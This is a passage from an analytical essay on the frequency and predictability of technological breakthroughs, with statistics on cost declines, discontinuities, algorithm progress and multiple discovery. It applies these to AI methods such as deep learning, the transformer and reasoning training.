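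A 1,000-fold fall in a product's cost is a similarly demanding standard to the first test's 1,000-fold range of compute, though cost has no exact equivalent of that range. Five technologies in the data meet this standard. The table also includes laser diodes, which became cheaper quickly but have only a short record. Except for solar, each total is the average rate compounded over the length of the record.

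| Technology | Length of record | Average fall in cost per year | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 years | 39% | about 100 million-fold |
| Memory chips | 37 years | 36% | about 10 million-fold |
| Hard disks | 20 years | 44% | about 60,000-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 13 years | 57% | about 24,000-fold |
| Solar modules | 1956 to 2013 | about 10% since 1980 | about 2,330-fold |
| Laser diodes | 13 years | 30% | about 75-fold |

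Memory chips consist largely of transistors, so a stricter count would have four entries. Five in 66 is not a success rate for technologies in general, because the researchers included what they could find data on, and much of the chemical data comes from a single book published in 1972. The longest record, for American milk, covers 79 years, so if printing made books a thousand times cheaper, the data would not show it. A thousand-year count of this kind is in effect a count of the last century. It is limited by missing records, much as the AI count is limited by a lack of computers.

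### Which of these resemble a scalable AI method?

Wright's law has the same mathematical form as the simplest scaling law for AI, L = a × C^(−α), but the inputs are different. In Wright's law, x is the total number of units the industry has ever made, so the thousandth airplane is cheaper than the first. In the scaling law, C is the compute used to train one model, so a laboratory gets a better model by putting more compute into a single model, not by training the same small model a thousand times.

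*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, not new designs. A scaling law also describes one design given more of an input, whereas Moore's law usually covers a succession of designs. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential trends in computer hardware as the sum of many S-curves, each from a separate innovation that started slowly, improved quickly and then levelled off. On this view, the transformer corresponds to one of the S-curves, and the entire history of AI since the 1950s corresponds to Moore's law.

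The transistor is still the best match. Farmer and Lafond note that making transistors smaller also makes them faster, cheaper and less power-hungry, so engineers could keep repeating one basic step and gain in several ways each time. Transistors also work in almost any electronic device and beat vacuum tubes at equal cost, which correspond to the second and third tests. The analogy is imperfect because each reduction in size needed new manufacturing techniques.

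DNA sequencing and hard disks improved over a large enough range, but each does one job. Sequencing costs also fell partly because the method changed, when laboratories switched around 2008 to machines that read millions of fragments at once. Solar modules do one job too, although the electricity they produce has many uses.

Most of the general-purpose technologies have the opposite weakness. They are useful almost everywhere but can't improve without limit at what they do. An engine that turns 1% of its fuel's energy into work can become at most 100 times as efficient. The factory system and mass production scale in the everyday sense that a bigger factory makes more of the same product at a lower cost each, whereas a scalable AI method yields a better product.

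The list of general-purpose technologies is also too coarse to show how often methods appear within AI. AI would be one entry that includes deep learning, the transformer and reasoning training. Within another entry, the closest comparison would be the number of times engineers found a fundamentally better kind of steam engine.

### The totals

The ranges for AI methods are the same as in the fifty-year count. The low figure for general-purpose technologies includes only steam and electricity, the only two that some scholars accept, and the high figure adds lasers and AI to the 16 on the 2005 list. The count of technologies whose cost fell 1,000-fold is five, or one if they must also be useful for many kinds of task, as the transistor is. Better records could raise that count considerably.

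| Definition | Total from 1026 to 2026 | Range | Years in which an entry could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable AI methods, coarse count | 2 | 1 to 4 | about 80, perhaps fewer |
| Scalable AI methods, fine count | 4 | 4 to 6, with the two candidates from 2026 | about 80, perhaps fewer |
| General-purpose technologies | 16 | 2 to 18 | 1,000 |
| Technologies with a 1,000-fold fall in cost | 5 | 1 to 5, from incomplete data | about 100 |

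Only the total for general-purpose technologies can fairly be divided by a thousand years, and even that average doesn't describe any one century well. In *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs*, Carlaw and Lipsey model economic growth by assuming an average of 35 years between new general-purpose technologies. In the list they made with Bekar, the average gap is about 60 years over the whole millennium and about 18 years since the late eighteenth century.

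## How often do major advances occur in computing and other technologies?

Lists of general-purpose technologies depend on someone's judgement of what was important. Researchers have also tried to measure advances more directly, by looking for sudden jumps in records such as bridge length, or by tracing the fastest known algorithm for each of more than a hundred problems. Others have tested whether important inventions cluster in time. These studies suggest that large advances are rare in any one line of work and arrive irregularly across the whole economy, with no cycle that forecasters could rely on.

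### Jumps worth a century of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last expanded in 2020) is the broadest search for sudden jumps in technology. The researchers collected suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They then chose measures with usable historical data and worked out how fast each had been improving. They defined the size of a jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it took.

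*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. From 1826 to 1929, the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, 39 of them equal to at least a century. Many of these came from patchy data, where a new point can look surprising only because nobody knows the earlier trend. AI Impacts judged that just 14 of the century-long jumps were clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events produced all 14, since one event can cause a jump in several measures.

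| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of a military payload | 351 |
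| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The average trend had about one of these jumps per thousand years. Pooling the years of every trend gives a lower rate, about one per 5,000 years (0.02% a year), because some of the records begin with thousands of years of sparse data. But nine of the ten events date from 1858 or later, so a long average understates the modern rate, as it does for general-purpose technologies. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one clear century-long jump, and only two had more than one.

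AI Impacts picked these trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so it describes its results as a "loose upper bound" on how often jumps occur in similar trends. But the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history, so they may have missed some jumps. Even in this sample, the clear century-long jumps accounted for just 14% of the progress in an average trend.

The results also depend on which measure and which curve the researchers chose. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier ships better. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

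### Faster progress without a jump

In the coarse count, AlexNet marks the arrival of deep learning, but AI Impacts found that its improvement in image recognition fell short of a ten-year jump. The comparison is weak because the competition had been running for only two years. Still, it shows that a scalable method can transform a field without producing a large jump when it first appears.

A scalable method is more like a change in the rate of progress than a jump, and the same data contain several such changes. The highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The number of books in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. Grace suspects that the change in rate is often the more basic event, and that the jump is just its start.

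AI may have had such a change recently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on one scale of capability, places the best-fitting break in the trend in April 2024. Capability rose 1.95 times as fast after that date as before it, just short of the doubling that the study had set as its threshold for an acceleration. OpenAI released o1 five months later, so if reasoning training caused the change, either the fitted date is slightly early or laboratories were already using the method in other models.

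Some jumps come from gradual progress that nobody was measuring. Airplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The plane that did so in 1919 was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Grace argues that people who followed rocket speeds could likewise have predicted the 1957 jump, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent.

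A method whose compute-equivalent gain grows with scale could produce a similar surprise, so a sudden change in published results is poor evidence that the idea behind it is new.

### Half of algorithm families barely improved

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied problems presented as important in 57 computer-science textbooks, to avoid selecting for dramatic cases. They used more than 1,137 research papers to trace the algorithms for each problem. This gave them 113 families, or sets of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list.

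They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if its number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. Suppose one algorithm takes n steps on a problem of size n and another takes log₂ n. The second is 4 times as fast with 16 items and about 50,000 times as fast with a million. The advantage grows with scale, much as the transformer's lead over the LSTM does.

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even for large problems. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, for example because the number of steps needed to solve a problem had grown exponentially with its size and now grew much more slowly. In between, progress depended on the size of the problem. The median family improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. Computer hardware improved faster than 82% of families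 at the smallest of these sizes and 57% at the largest.

The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. If a typical family's first algorithm was 40 years old, that would be one improvement every 28 years. Sherry and Thompson contrast these "large, but infrequent improvements" with the steady gains in hardware.

A few families had several large improvements, sometimes in quick succession. For example, the problem of finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum had three in five years. Ulf Grenander's first algorithm, from 1977, took about n³ steps, or a billion billion for a list of a million numbers. Within two years Grenander had reduced this to n², or a trillion, and Shamos to n log n, or about 20 million. Kadane's algorithm of 1982 took n steps, or a million. No later algorithm can improve on this growth rate, because a program has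 to read every number at least once.

The most dramatic improvement, from exponential time to something manageable, can happen to a problem only once. In other algorithm families, there may be no improvements left to find, or researchers may have found the easy ones first. Progress peaked in the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the families already known, and then slowed. Sherry and Thompson can't tell how much of the slowdown came from algorithms reaching their theoretical limits and how much from researchers turning to approximate methods.

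The study leaves out those approximate methods, which include neural networks. It also does not count gains from spreading the same work across many processors, which was the transformer's main advantage. By its rules, the transformer would count as a step backwards from the LSTM, because the transformer's computation grows with the square of the text's length. The study is therefore better evidence of how unevenly research produces gains than of how often discoveries occur in AI.

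### Random arrivals look bunched

To decide whether advances come in waves, researchers need to know what purely random timing would look like. The standard model is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of exactly k events in t years is

P(k) = (λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The chance of waiting more than t years for the next event is e^(−λt), however long ago the last one was.

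Suppose inventions arrive at random, with an average of 20 a century. The average decade then has two.

| Inventions in a decade | Chance | Expected number of such decades in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 1.8 |
| 4 or more | 14.3% | 1.4 |

A century has a 59% chance of containing both a decade with no inventions and a decade with at least four. A historian could easily call the first a time of stagnation and the second a technological revolution, even though the difference was due only to chance. The gaps between inventions average five years, but about 18% are shorter than one year and 13.5% are longer than ten.

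In a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. A clearly larger variance, called overdispersion, means the events are more bunched than chance would explain, and a clearly smaller one means they are more regular.

### Do inventions come in waves?

In 1939 the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that capitalism grows in waves of about 50 years, driven by radical innovations. Later economists took this to mean that major innovations come in clusters about 50 years apart. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, points out that Schumpeter never required clusters, since a single radical enough innovation could start a wave.

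*Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (Kleinknecht, 1987) makes one of the best-known cases that basic innovations come in clusters. Kleinknecht added together three lists of basic innovations, each with 133 to 170 entries, and compared the average number a year between periods when the theory predicted many and periods when it predicted few. Most of the differences were statistically significant after about 1860. One of the lists has 1.8 innovations a year from 1881 to 1901, 0.8 a year from 1901 to 1927 and 1.4 a year from 1927 to 1962.

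An innovation that appeared on all three lists counted three times. This was meant to give more weight to the cases everybody agreed on, but it also exaggerates bunching. If random events each count three times, the mean triples while the variance rises ninefold. However, Kleinknecht found similar waves in the separate lists, so triple counting can't fully explain them.

Silverberg's other objections are harder to answer. Kleinknecht assumed in his test that the counts followed a normal distribution, which describes small whole numbers poorly. Dividing history into supposed waves before testing can also pick out periods that were busy or quiet by chance. Kleinknecht had shifted the boundaries by a few years and found similar results, and he accepted that there had been too few waves to prove that they recur regularly.

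*Breaking the waves* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2003) builds a new series that counts each innovation once, under its earliest date, and tests whether the series fits a Poisson process. The test had to let the average rate change, because innovations became much more common over time. In earlier work, Silverberg and a colleague had found the rate rising by 0.5% to 1% a year, doubling every 70 to 140 years.

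The innovations were still somewhat more clustered than a Poisson process with a rising rate would predict. A negative binomial model, in which the rate also varies at random, fit better. For example, if the rate is equally likely to be one or three innovations a year, the mean is two but the variance is three. The tests showed no regular cycle and no sign that one cluster helped to cause another. In the working-paper version, Silverberg and Verspagen (2000) wrote that supporters of innovation-driven long waves had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

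De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data, which cover 1764 to 1976. They fitted 66 cycle lengths one at a time, then put the five that worked best (5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years) into a single model. The 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant in the combined model.

The other three are less convincing than they look, because testing 66 cycle lengths will probably turn up some that fit by luck. A crude correction is to multiply each p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a fit at least as good) by 66. This raises the p-value from 0.8% to 54% for the 5-year cycle and from 0.5% to 30% for the 24-year cycle, but to only 0.7% for the 61-year cycle.

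But the case for random clusters is stronger than the case for a cycle. The data cover only three and a half cycles of 61 years. De Groot and Franses's model also assumes a simpler long-term trend than the one Silverberg and Verspagen preferred, so the slow cycle may partly reflect a badly fitting trend. The model doesn't allow for the extra random variation either, which probably makes its p-values too small.

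### When a long wait predicts a longer one

Within a single line of work, the time since the last advance does seem to help predict when the next will come. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studied 6.8 million attempts to set records on about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, ranging from superconductors to Formula 1 racing. The data included 10,439 AI algorithms competing on 385 tasks. In every field, records came in bursts with long gaps between them, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next wait tended to be.

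Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which each attempt either starts again from nothing or refines part of the current best solution. A successful refinement moves the search to another part that nobody has improved yet, so one record often leads quickly to others. When a part is already very good, most attempts to improve it fail. On a task with a long history, the chance that the next w attempts will all fail is roughly

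1 / (1 + w/Q)

where Q is the number of attempts since the last record. After 100 failures, there is about a 50% chance that the next 100 attempts will fail too, and a 9% chance that the next 1,000 will. If records arrived by a Poisson process, once per 100 attempts on average, those chances would be 37% and 0.005%.

These results don't necessarily contradict Silverberg and Verspagen. One refinement can lead to another on the same task, but a new kind of engine does little to help someone invent a new plastic. Yin and Wang also count every record, however small, and measure the gaps between records in attempts rather than years. A gap of 1,000 attempts may last decades in a small field and a week in a crowded one.

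The fine count for AI looks a little like one of these bursts. Human feedback and reasoning training both build on pre-trained transformers, and they were shown to work at scale two and four years after GPT-3. The transformer was closer to a fresh start. If Yin and Wang's model applies, the recent pace of the fine count is a poor guide to how soon a replacement for the transformer will appear.

### How little four events can show

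The coarse count contains two methods, which became established in 2012 and 2020. The single eight-year gap between them is not enough to test whether methods arrive at regular intervals. A third method would add a second gap, but to pass the usual 5% test for regularity, the shorter gap would have to make up at least 47.5% of the total, which happens only 5% of the time if the timing is random. If the two gaps added up to 20 years, for example, they could be split no more unevenly than 9.5 and 10.5.

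Such a test would miss most real patterns. Suppose new methods always arrived 5 to 15 years apart, with every gap in that range equally likely. That regularity would be very useful to a forecaster, but the test would detect it only about 19% of the time with two gaps. A similar test based on the shortest of three gaps would detect it about 43% of the time.

The fine count has three gaps, of eight, two and two years. The shortest is 17% of their total, well below the 26% that the test requires, so there is no evidence that the gaps are regular. This doesn't show that the timing is random either, because the test often fails to detect a real pattern.

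Whether the four methods form a cluster in time depends on the period considered and how the methods are dated. All four were proved at scale within 12 years. If four events fall at random in the 50 years from 1976 to 2026, the chance that they all fall within some 12-year stretch is about 4.5%, just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But if nobody had enough compute for such methods before 2000, only 26 years are relevant, and the chance rises to 26%. The cluster also disappears if the methods are dated by when their ideas appeared, which was between 1986 and 2024.

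A simpler test compares the first 25 years with the second 25 to see whether the rate rose. By date of proof, all four methods fall in the second half. At a constant rate this would happen 6.25% of the time (1 in 16), so four events can't give a result significant at the 5% level, even when all of them fall in the second half. Even with a 6.25% threshold, the test would detect a true tripling of the rate only 32% of the time.

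The Poisson process is therefore a convenient starting assumption for AI, but only because data are scarce. Researchers would need 23 events to have an 80% chance of detecting a tripled rate at the 5% significance level. At four events every 50 years, collecting that many would take nearly 290 years.

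## Were the discoveries luck, or would someone else soon have made them?

The dates of four methods can't show whether any of them depended on the people who found it. If Google's researchers had never designed the transformer, another team might have published something similar within a year, or the field might still be training LSTMs. Historians and sociologists of science usually study such questions by looking at who else was working on the same idea and how close they got.

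A discovery can owe something to luck in at least four ways:

1. Luck in who made it. Several people were close, and small accidents decided which of them came first.
2. Luck in when it came. The same discovery could easily have come decades earlier or later.
3. Luck in hardware. The method needed machines that somebody had already built for another purpose.
4. Luck in nature. The mathematics and the data happen to allow a method that works so well.

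Luck can decide who makes a discovery first, even when someone else would soon have made it. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) recounts that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in 1876 a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Bell was lucky to be first, but the world would have had the telephone at about the same time without him.

### The argument from multiple discovery

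In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railroad. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railroad independently, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether this wasn't inevitable once railroads and electric motors existed.

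By 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, had 261 cases and a bolder conclusion. The full argument has four premises:

1. In a great many cases, two or more people have independently made the same discovery.
2. They did so because they shared the same knowledge, tools and problems, which had brought the discovery within reach.
3. If one of them had dropped out, another would therefore have made the discovery soon anyway.
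4. Discoveries with only one known discoverer are no different. Other people were on the way but stopped when they heard the news.

If all four are true, most discoveries would have come at about the same time no matter who worked on them. Merton wrote that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him. His evidence included the many results that Henry Cavendish left unpublished and other scientists later found for themselves. Merton also argued from how much scientists worry about being first, which makes sense if they know that others are close behind. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments.

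Cavendish had found a form of Ohm's law by 1781, but Georg Ohm didn't publish it until 1827. The law is therefore a better example of a discovery that was bound to come eventually than of one that was bound to come soon. The distinction matters in forecasting because a delay of 46 years is very different from a delay of one year.

Merton himself accepted, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians know who succeeded, but they usually don't know how many others tried the same problem and failed. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of people working on a problem to one or two, the discovery might no longer be inevitable. He also thought that other scientists would eventually have made all of a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken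 many scientists to match one genius.

### How common are second inventors?

Lists of multiple discoveries leave out every discovery that only one person made. Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists therefore show only that multiple discovery can happen. Measuring how often it happens requires starting with a set of discoveries and checking each one for a second discoverer. Clancy collected several attempts to do this for ordinary research, and Potter attempted it for famous inventions.

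| Sample | Share with more than one independent discoverer |
|---|---|
| US patent applications, 1996 to 2012 | at most about 0.02% |
| Research projects of 1,947 academics, 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999 to 2017 | 2.9% |
| About 190 historic inventions, 1800 to 1970, counting successes and near-successes | 38% |
| The same inventions, also counting serious attempts and workable descriptions | 55% |

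The 1966 figure comes from a survey in which 1.2% of academics said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Clancy doubled that percentage, assuming the average project was half finished.

The huge difference between ordinary papers and historic inventions probably reflects how many people were trying. Important problems attract more people, which makes it more likely that at least two will succeed. In the protein study, proteins that several teams solved independently received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

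Potter's percentages also depend on what counts as the same invention. He included Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor, although nobody could have built a working one with the materials of the time. *Progression of the Inevitable*, on Kevin Kelly's website, cites a history that names 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, but many of the early bulbs were impractical. With a loose enough definition, nearly every invention has several inventors. It is just as hard to judge whether inventors worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made. Potter left out such cases where he could identify them.

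### Co-discoverers and chance

Multiple discoveries would also occur if discovery were largely a matter of chance. In *Select Publication Abstracts*, the psychologist Dean Simonton describes a 1978 study in which he tested this with the Poisson distribution, counting discoverers per idea instead of events per decade.

Suppose each possible discovery has an average of one discoverer before the news spreads. The formula then gives no discoverer for 37% of them, exactly one for another 37%, two for 18% and three or more for 8%. We can't count the discoveries that nobody made, but we can estimate the average from the ratio of discoveries with exactly two discoverers to those with exactly three. That ratio should be three to one if the average is one, and one to one if the average is three.

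Simonton found that this distribution predicted almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. The fit implied that the lists had missed many multiples, especially those with only a few discoverers, and that a large proportion of possible discoveries had failed completely. A year later he compared three explanations using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance explained the data best, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius.

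These results weaken the inference that a discovery was inevitable because a second person also made it, since pairs can occur even when more than a third of possible discoveries go unmade. But that many go unmade because the average number of discoverers is low, not because discovery is random. With an average of three discoverers, only 5% of possible discoveries would have none, and 80% would have at least two. Shared knowledge and tools can raise the average even if who succeeds is a matter of chance, and Simonton combined the theories in roughly this way.

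Potter's 38% would fit an average of about 0.9 inventors per invention, which would mean that nobody made about 41% of comparable inventions in the time available, though some would have come later. The estimate is very rough, because it gives every invention the same average, and because different models of chance can produce the same mix of double and triple discoveries but give different numbers of ideas that nobody finds. For AI, the number of serious contenders for each method matters more.

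### Who else had the methods in AI?

Backpropagation is the clearest case in the history of AI of several people independently making the same discovery. In a 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, Paul Werbos proposed using Linnainmaa's 1970 algorithm to train neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985, a year before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published theirs. Even under a strict definition of what counts as the same discovery, three groups made it within about a year of one another.

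The earlier versions had little effect on AI. Merton argued that it is useful for several people to make the same discovery independently, because the first announcement often goes unnoticed. So an early idea may not have much effect if nobody is ready to use it.

AlexNet, the network behind deep learning's 2012 success, also had a close parallel. In 2011 a Swiss team led by Dan Cireşan won a traffic-sign recognition contest with a convolutional network trained on graphics processors, which outperformed the human test subjects. The two networks weren't fully independent, since both built on LeCun's work. But if Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had never built AlexNet, researchers would still have had strong evidence that large convolutional networks worked.

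In 2018 three groups showed within six months that a network could learn from ordinary text and then transfer what it had learned to other tasks. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published ULMFiT in January, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published ELMo in February, and OpenAI published the first GPT in June. ELMo supplied its internal representations of words to a separate program, whereas the other two kept training the whole network for the new task. All three followed a 2015 Google paper that had pre-trained LSTMs on unlabelled text, and the GPT paper cited both ULMFiT and ELMo, so the timing reflects several groups building quickly on shared work more than pure coincidence.

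Only GPT used a transformer. ULMFiT and ELMo both used LSTMs, which is good evidence that pre-training on text would have become popular even if nobody had invented the transformer.

The transformer has no twin as close as these. The nearest is a translation network that Facebook researchers published in May 2017, a month before the transformer. They also removed the LSTM's running memory so that the network could process all the words of a text at once during training. But they replaced most of it with convolutions and kept attention, the weighted comparison between words, only as a supplement. Facebook's network scored 25.2 on the English-to-German test where the transformer scored 28.4. Potter would probably class it as a serious attempt at the same goal, though somebody stricter would call it a different invention.

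### How independent were DeepSeek and Kimi?

On 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, two Chinese laboratories released models with comparable abilities in mathematics and code: DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5. Morris writes in Freethink that o1 "led to" R1, and the dates are consistent with this.

The two later teams knew the most valuable fact, that the approach worked. OpenAI had described the general method and published a few examples of the model's reasoning, but not the training recipe. DeepSeek and Moonshot were in a position a bit like Hancock's with Goodyear's rubber, except that Hancock could examine the product and they had mostly a description.

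They had also built on their own earlier work or on published work. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google trained a language model on its own chains of reasoning, using only those that led to right answers. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning algorithm that raised a small model's score on a competition mathematics test from 46.8% to 51.7%. After R1 came out, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

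The similarity between R1 and Kimi k1.5 is more informative than the similarity of either to o1. Many researchers had guessed that o1 relied on an elaborate search through possible steps, or on a second network that judged each step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well for it. Moonshot also used neither. Both companies ended up mainly rewarding correct final answers, and since they published within days of each other, neither can have learned this from the other's report. This is good evidence that a capable team could find the method in about four months once it knew one existed, but it doesn't show much about how long the first discovery would have taken without OpenAI.

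Small improvements also have multiple inventors. Freethink mentions speculative decoding, a way to make language models answer faster, which researchers at Google and DeepMind seem to have developed at about the same time.

So luck played a large part in who made each discovery. For backpropagation, image recognition and pre-training, other people already had a working version or soon would have. Before o1, several teams also had much of what they needed for reasoning training. The transformer is the hardest case, because the argument depends on near misses and on how long its ingredients had been available.

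### How long would the transformer have taken?

The transformer team combined several recent inventions. Attention for translation and the Adam optimizer date from 2014. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer and make deep networks easier to train, date from 2015. Layer normalization, which keeps signals at a stable size, dates from 2016, and the transformer followed within a year. Ogburn and Thomas saw the same pattern in the electric railroad. It suggests that the design could not have come much earlier in the same form, though it doesn't show how much later it might have come.

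Clancy calculates that if somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing an idea in any given year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody else will publish it within 20 years, and that this falls to 12% if the yearly chance is 10%, as it might be for an important idea. The median delay would be about 27 years at 2.5% a year and between six and seven years at 10%. For a problem that several well-funded teams are working on at once, 30% a year may be closer, which gives a median delay of about two years.

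Translation was such a problem in 2017. Clancy thinks the discoveries most at risk of being missed are those whose importance wasn't apparent beforehand, because few people are trying to make them. The transformer partly fits this, since hardly anyone foresaw what it would do for AI in general. But a better translation system was valuable in itself, so the people who might have found the transformer had good reason to keep looking.

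Long delays do happen when researchers can't read one another's work. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians developed separate specialities. Clancy cites the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. AI researchers in 2017, by contrast, published nearly everything, usually within months.

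Forethought gives a different reason to expect a short delay. It argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, then with today's compute even a very badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM, because it might be 100 times as efficient instead of 1,000 times. Researchers would need much less skill, or "research taste", to notice that they had found something. Forethought concludes that the discovery probably couldn't be prevented for long, and uses this to criticise proposals to keep increasing compute while slowing research on algorithms.

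The argument depends on the transformer's lead over the LSTM growing with scale. In the first set of estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, a good transformer leads by about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. A clumsy version that wasted 90% of its compute would therefore lose to the LSTM at the smaller budget and win by about 2.8-fold at the larger one. A researcher who tried it at the smaller scale would probably drop the idea. But the larger test was easy to run by 2017, since one of the graphics cards that trained AlexNet could do 10^17 FLOP in a few days.

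Nobody has tested this counterfactual, and it has weak points. More compute makes a good design easier to recognise, but somebody still has to think of it and build it. Compute might also have grown more slowly if LSTMs had remained the best design, because companies would have had less reason to pay for large training runs. That objection is limited, though, because the transformer's lead was already around 77-fold to 91-fold at typical 2017 budgets, and a version that wasted 90% of its compute would still have led by about 8-fold. Finally, the rival in this imaginary 2026 might not be an LSTM. Researchers would have spent nine years improving networks like Facebook's, which would have made the transformer's advantage smaller.

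A delay of a few years therefore looks more likely than one of decades. The timing of deep learning depended more on the arrival of large datasets and suitable processors than on any one person.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) makes the best-known case for luck. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than other ideas. An idea that loses can look like a failure for years. Hooker thinks the problem is growing as companies build more specialised chips, because it becomes harder to work on ideas that those chips run badly.

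Deep learning was lucky that suitable hardware already existed. Companies had developed graphics processors mainly for video games, which need the same simple arithmetic on millions of pixels at once. Neural networks multiply large tables of numbers, which is also simple arithmetic that a machine can do in parallel.

Still, deep learning could have made progress without the gamers. In 2012 Google trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 ordinary machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. A year later a team from Stanford and the chipmaker Nvidia trained networks of about the same size on three machines with graphics processors. Without graphics processors, experiments would have been far more expensive, and only a few companies could have afforded the large ones. That would probably have delayed deep learning by some years, but the Google network shows that it wouldn't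 have stopped progress. Weather forecasting, physics and film-making also need large amounts of parallel arithmetic, so somebody would probably have built suitable chips eventually.

Later writers often apply Hooker's idea to the transformer. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) calls it "the ultimate winner of the GPU era" because it turns its computation into matrix multiplication, and argues that massive parallelism hides how inefficiently it learns from examples. (The same paper proposes a rival design based on local computation.)

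*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes a more careful case, accepting that the lottery doesn't prove the losing designs were better. It emphasises feedback. A design that trains efficiently on existing chips attracts more experiments, better software and more money, and these improve it further. After several years its dominance can look inevitable, even though it is partly due to convenience. This makes the third test for a scalable method even harder to apply fairly, because FLOP don't measure the years engineers have spent making one design run well.

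*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the lottery can speed up progress as well as delay it, since researchers move faster when they concentrate on what current machines can do. It suggests that the lottery may be holding back text diffusion, which might be better than today's language models in the long run but lacks efficient hardware. That example is not very convincing, because many text diffusion models also use a transformer and can run on the same chips as today's language models.

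The word "lottery" also fits the transformer less well than it fits deep learning. Nobody designed graphics processors for neural networks in the 1990s, but by 2017 the transformer's designers knew which machines they would use and chose a design that could run in parallel on them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can shape hardware too, by writing algorithms for chips that don't yet exist and so creating a market for them. Google had done something similar by 2015, when it was running neural networks on its own chips, built around matrix multiplication.

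Luck in hardware was important for deep learning, mostly because it made the method cheap enough for a university team to use in 2012. The transformer's fit with hardware was largely deliberate. We still don't know which other designs might have done well on different machines, because hardly anyone has had the chance to develop them on equal terms.

### Do other designs reach the same results?

The field was lucky to find the transformer if no other design could have produced today's language models, but it needed less luck if several designs could have.

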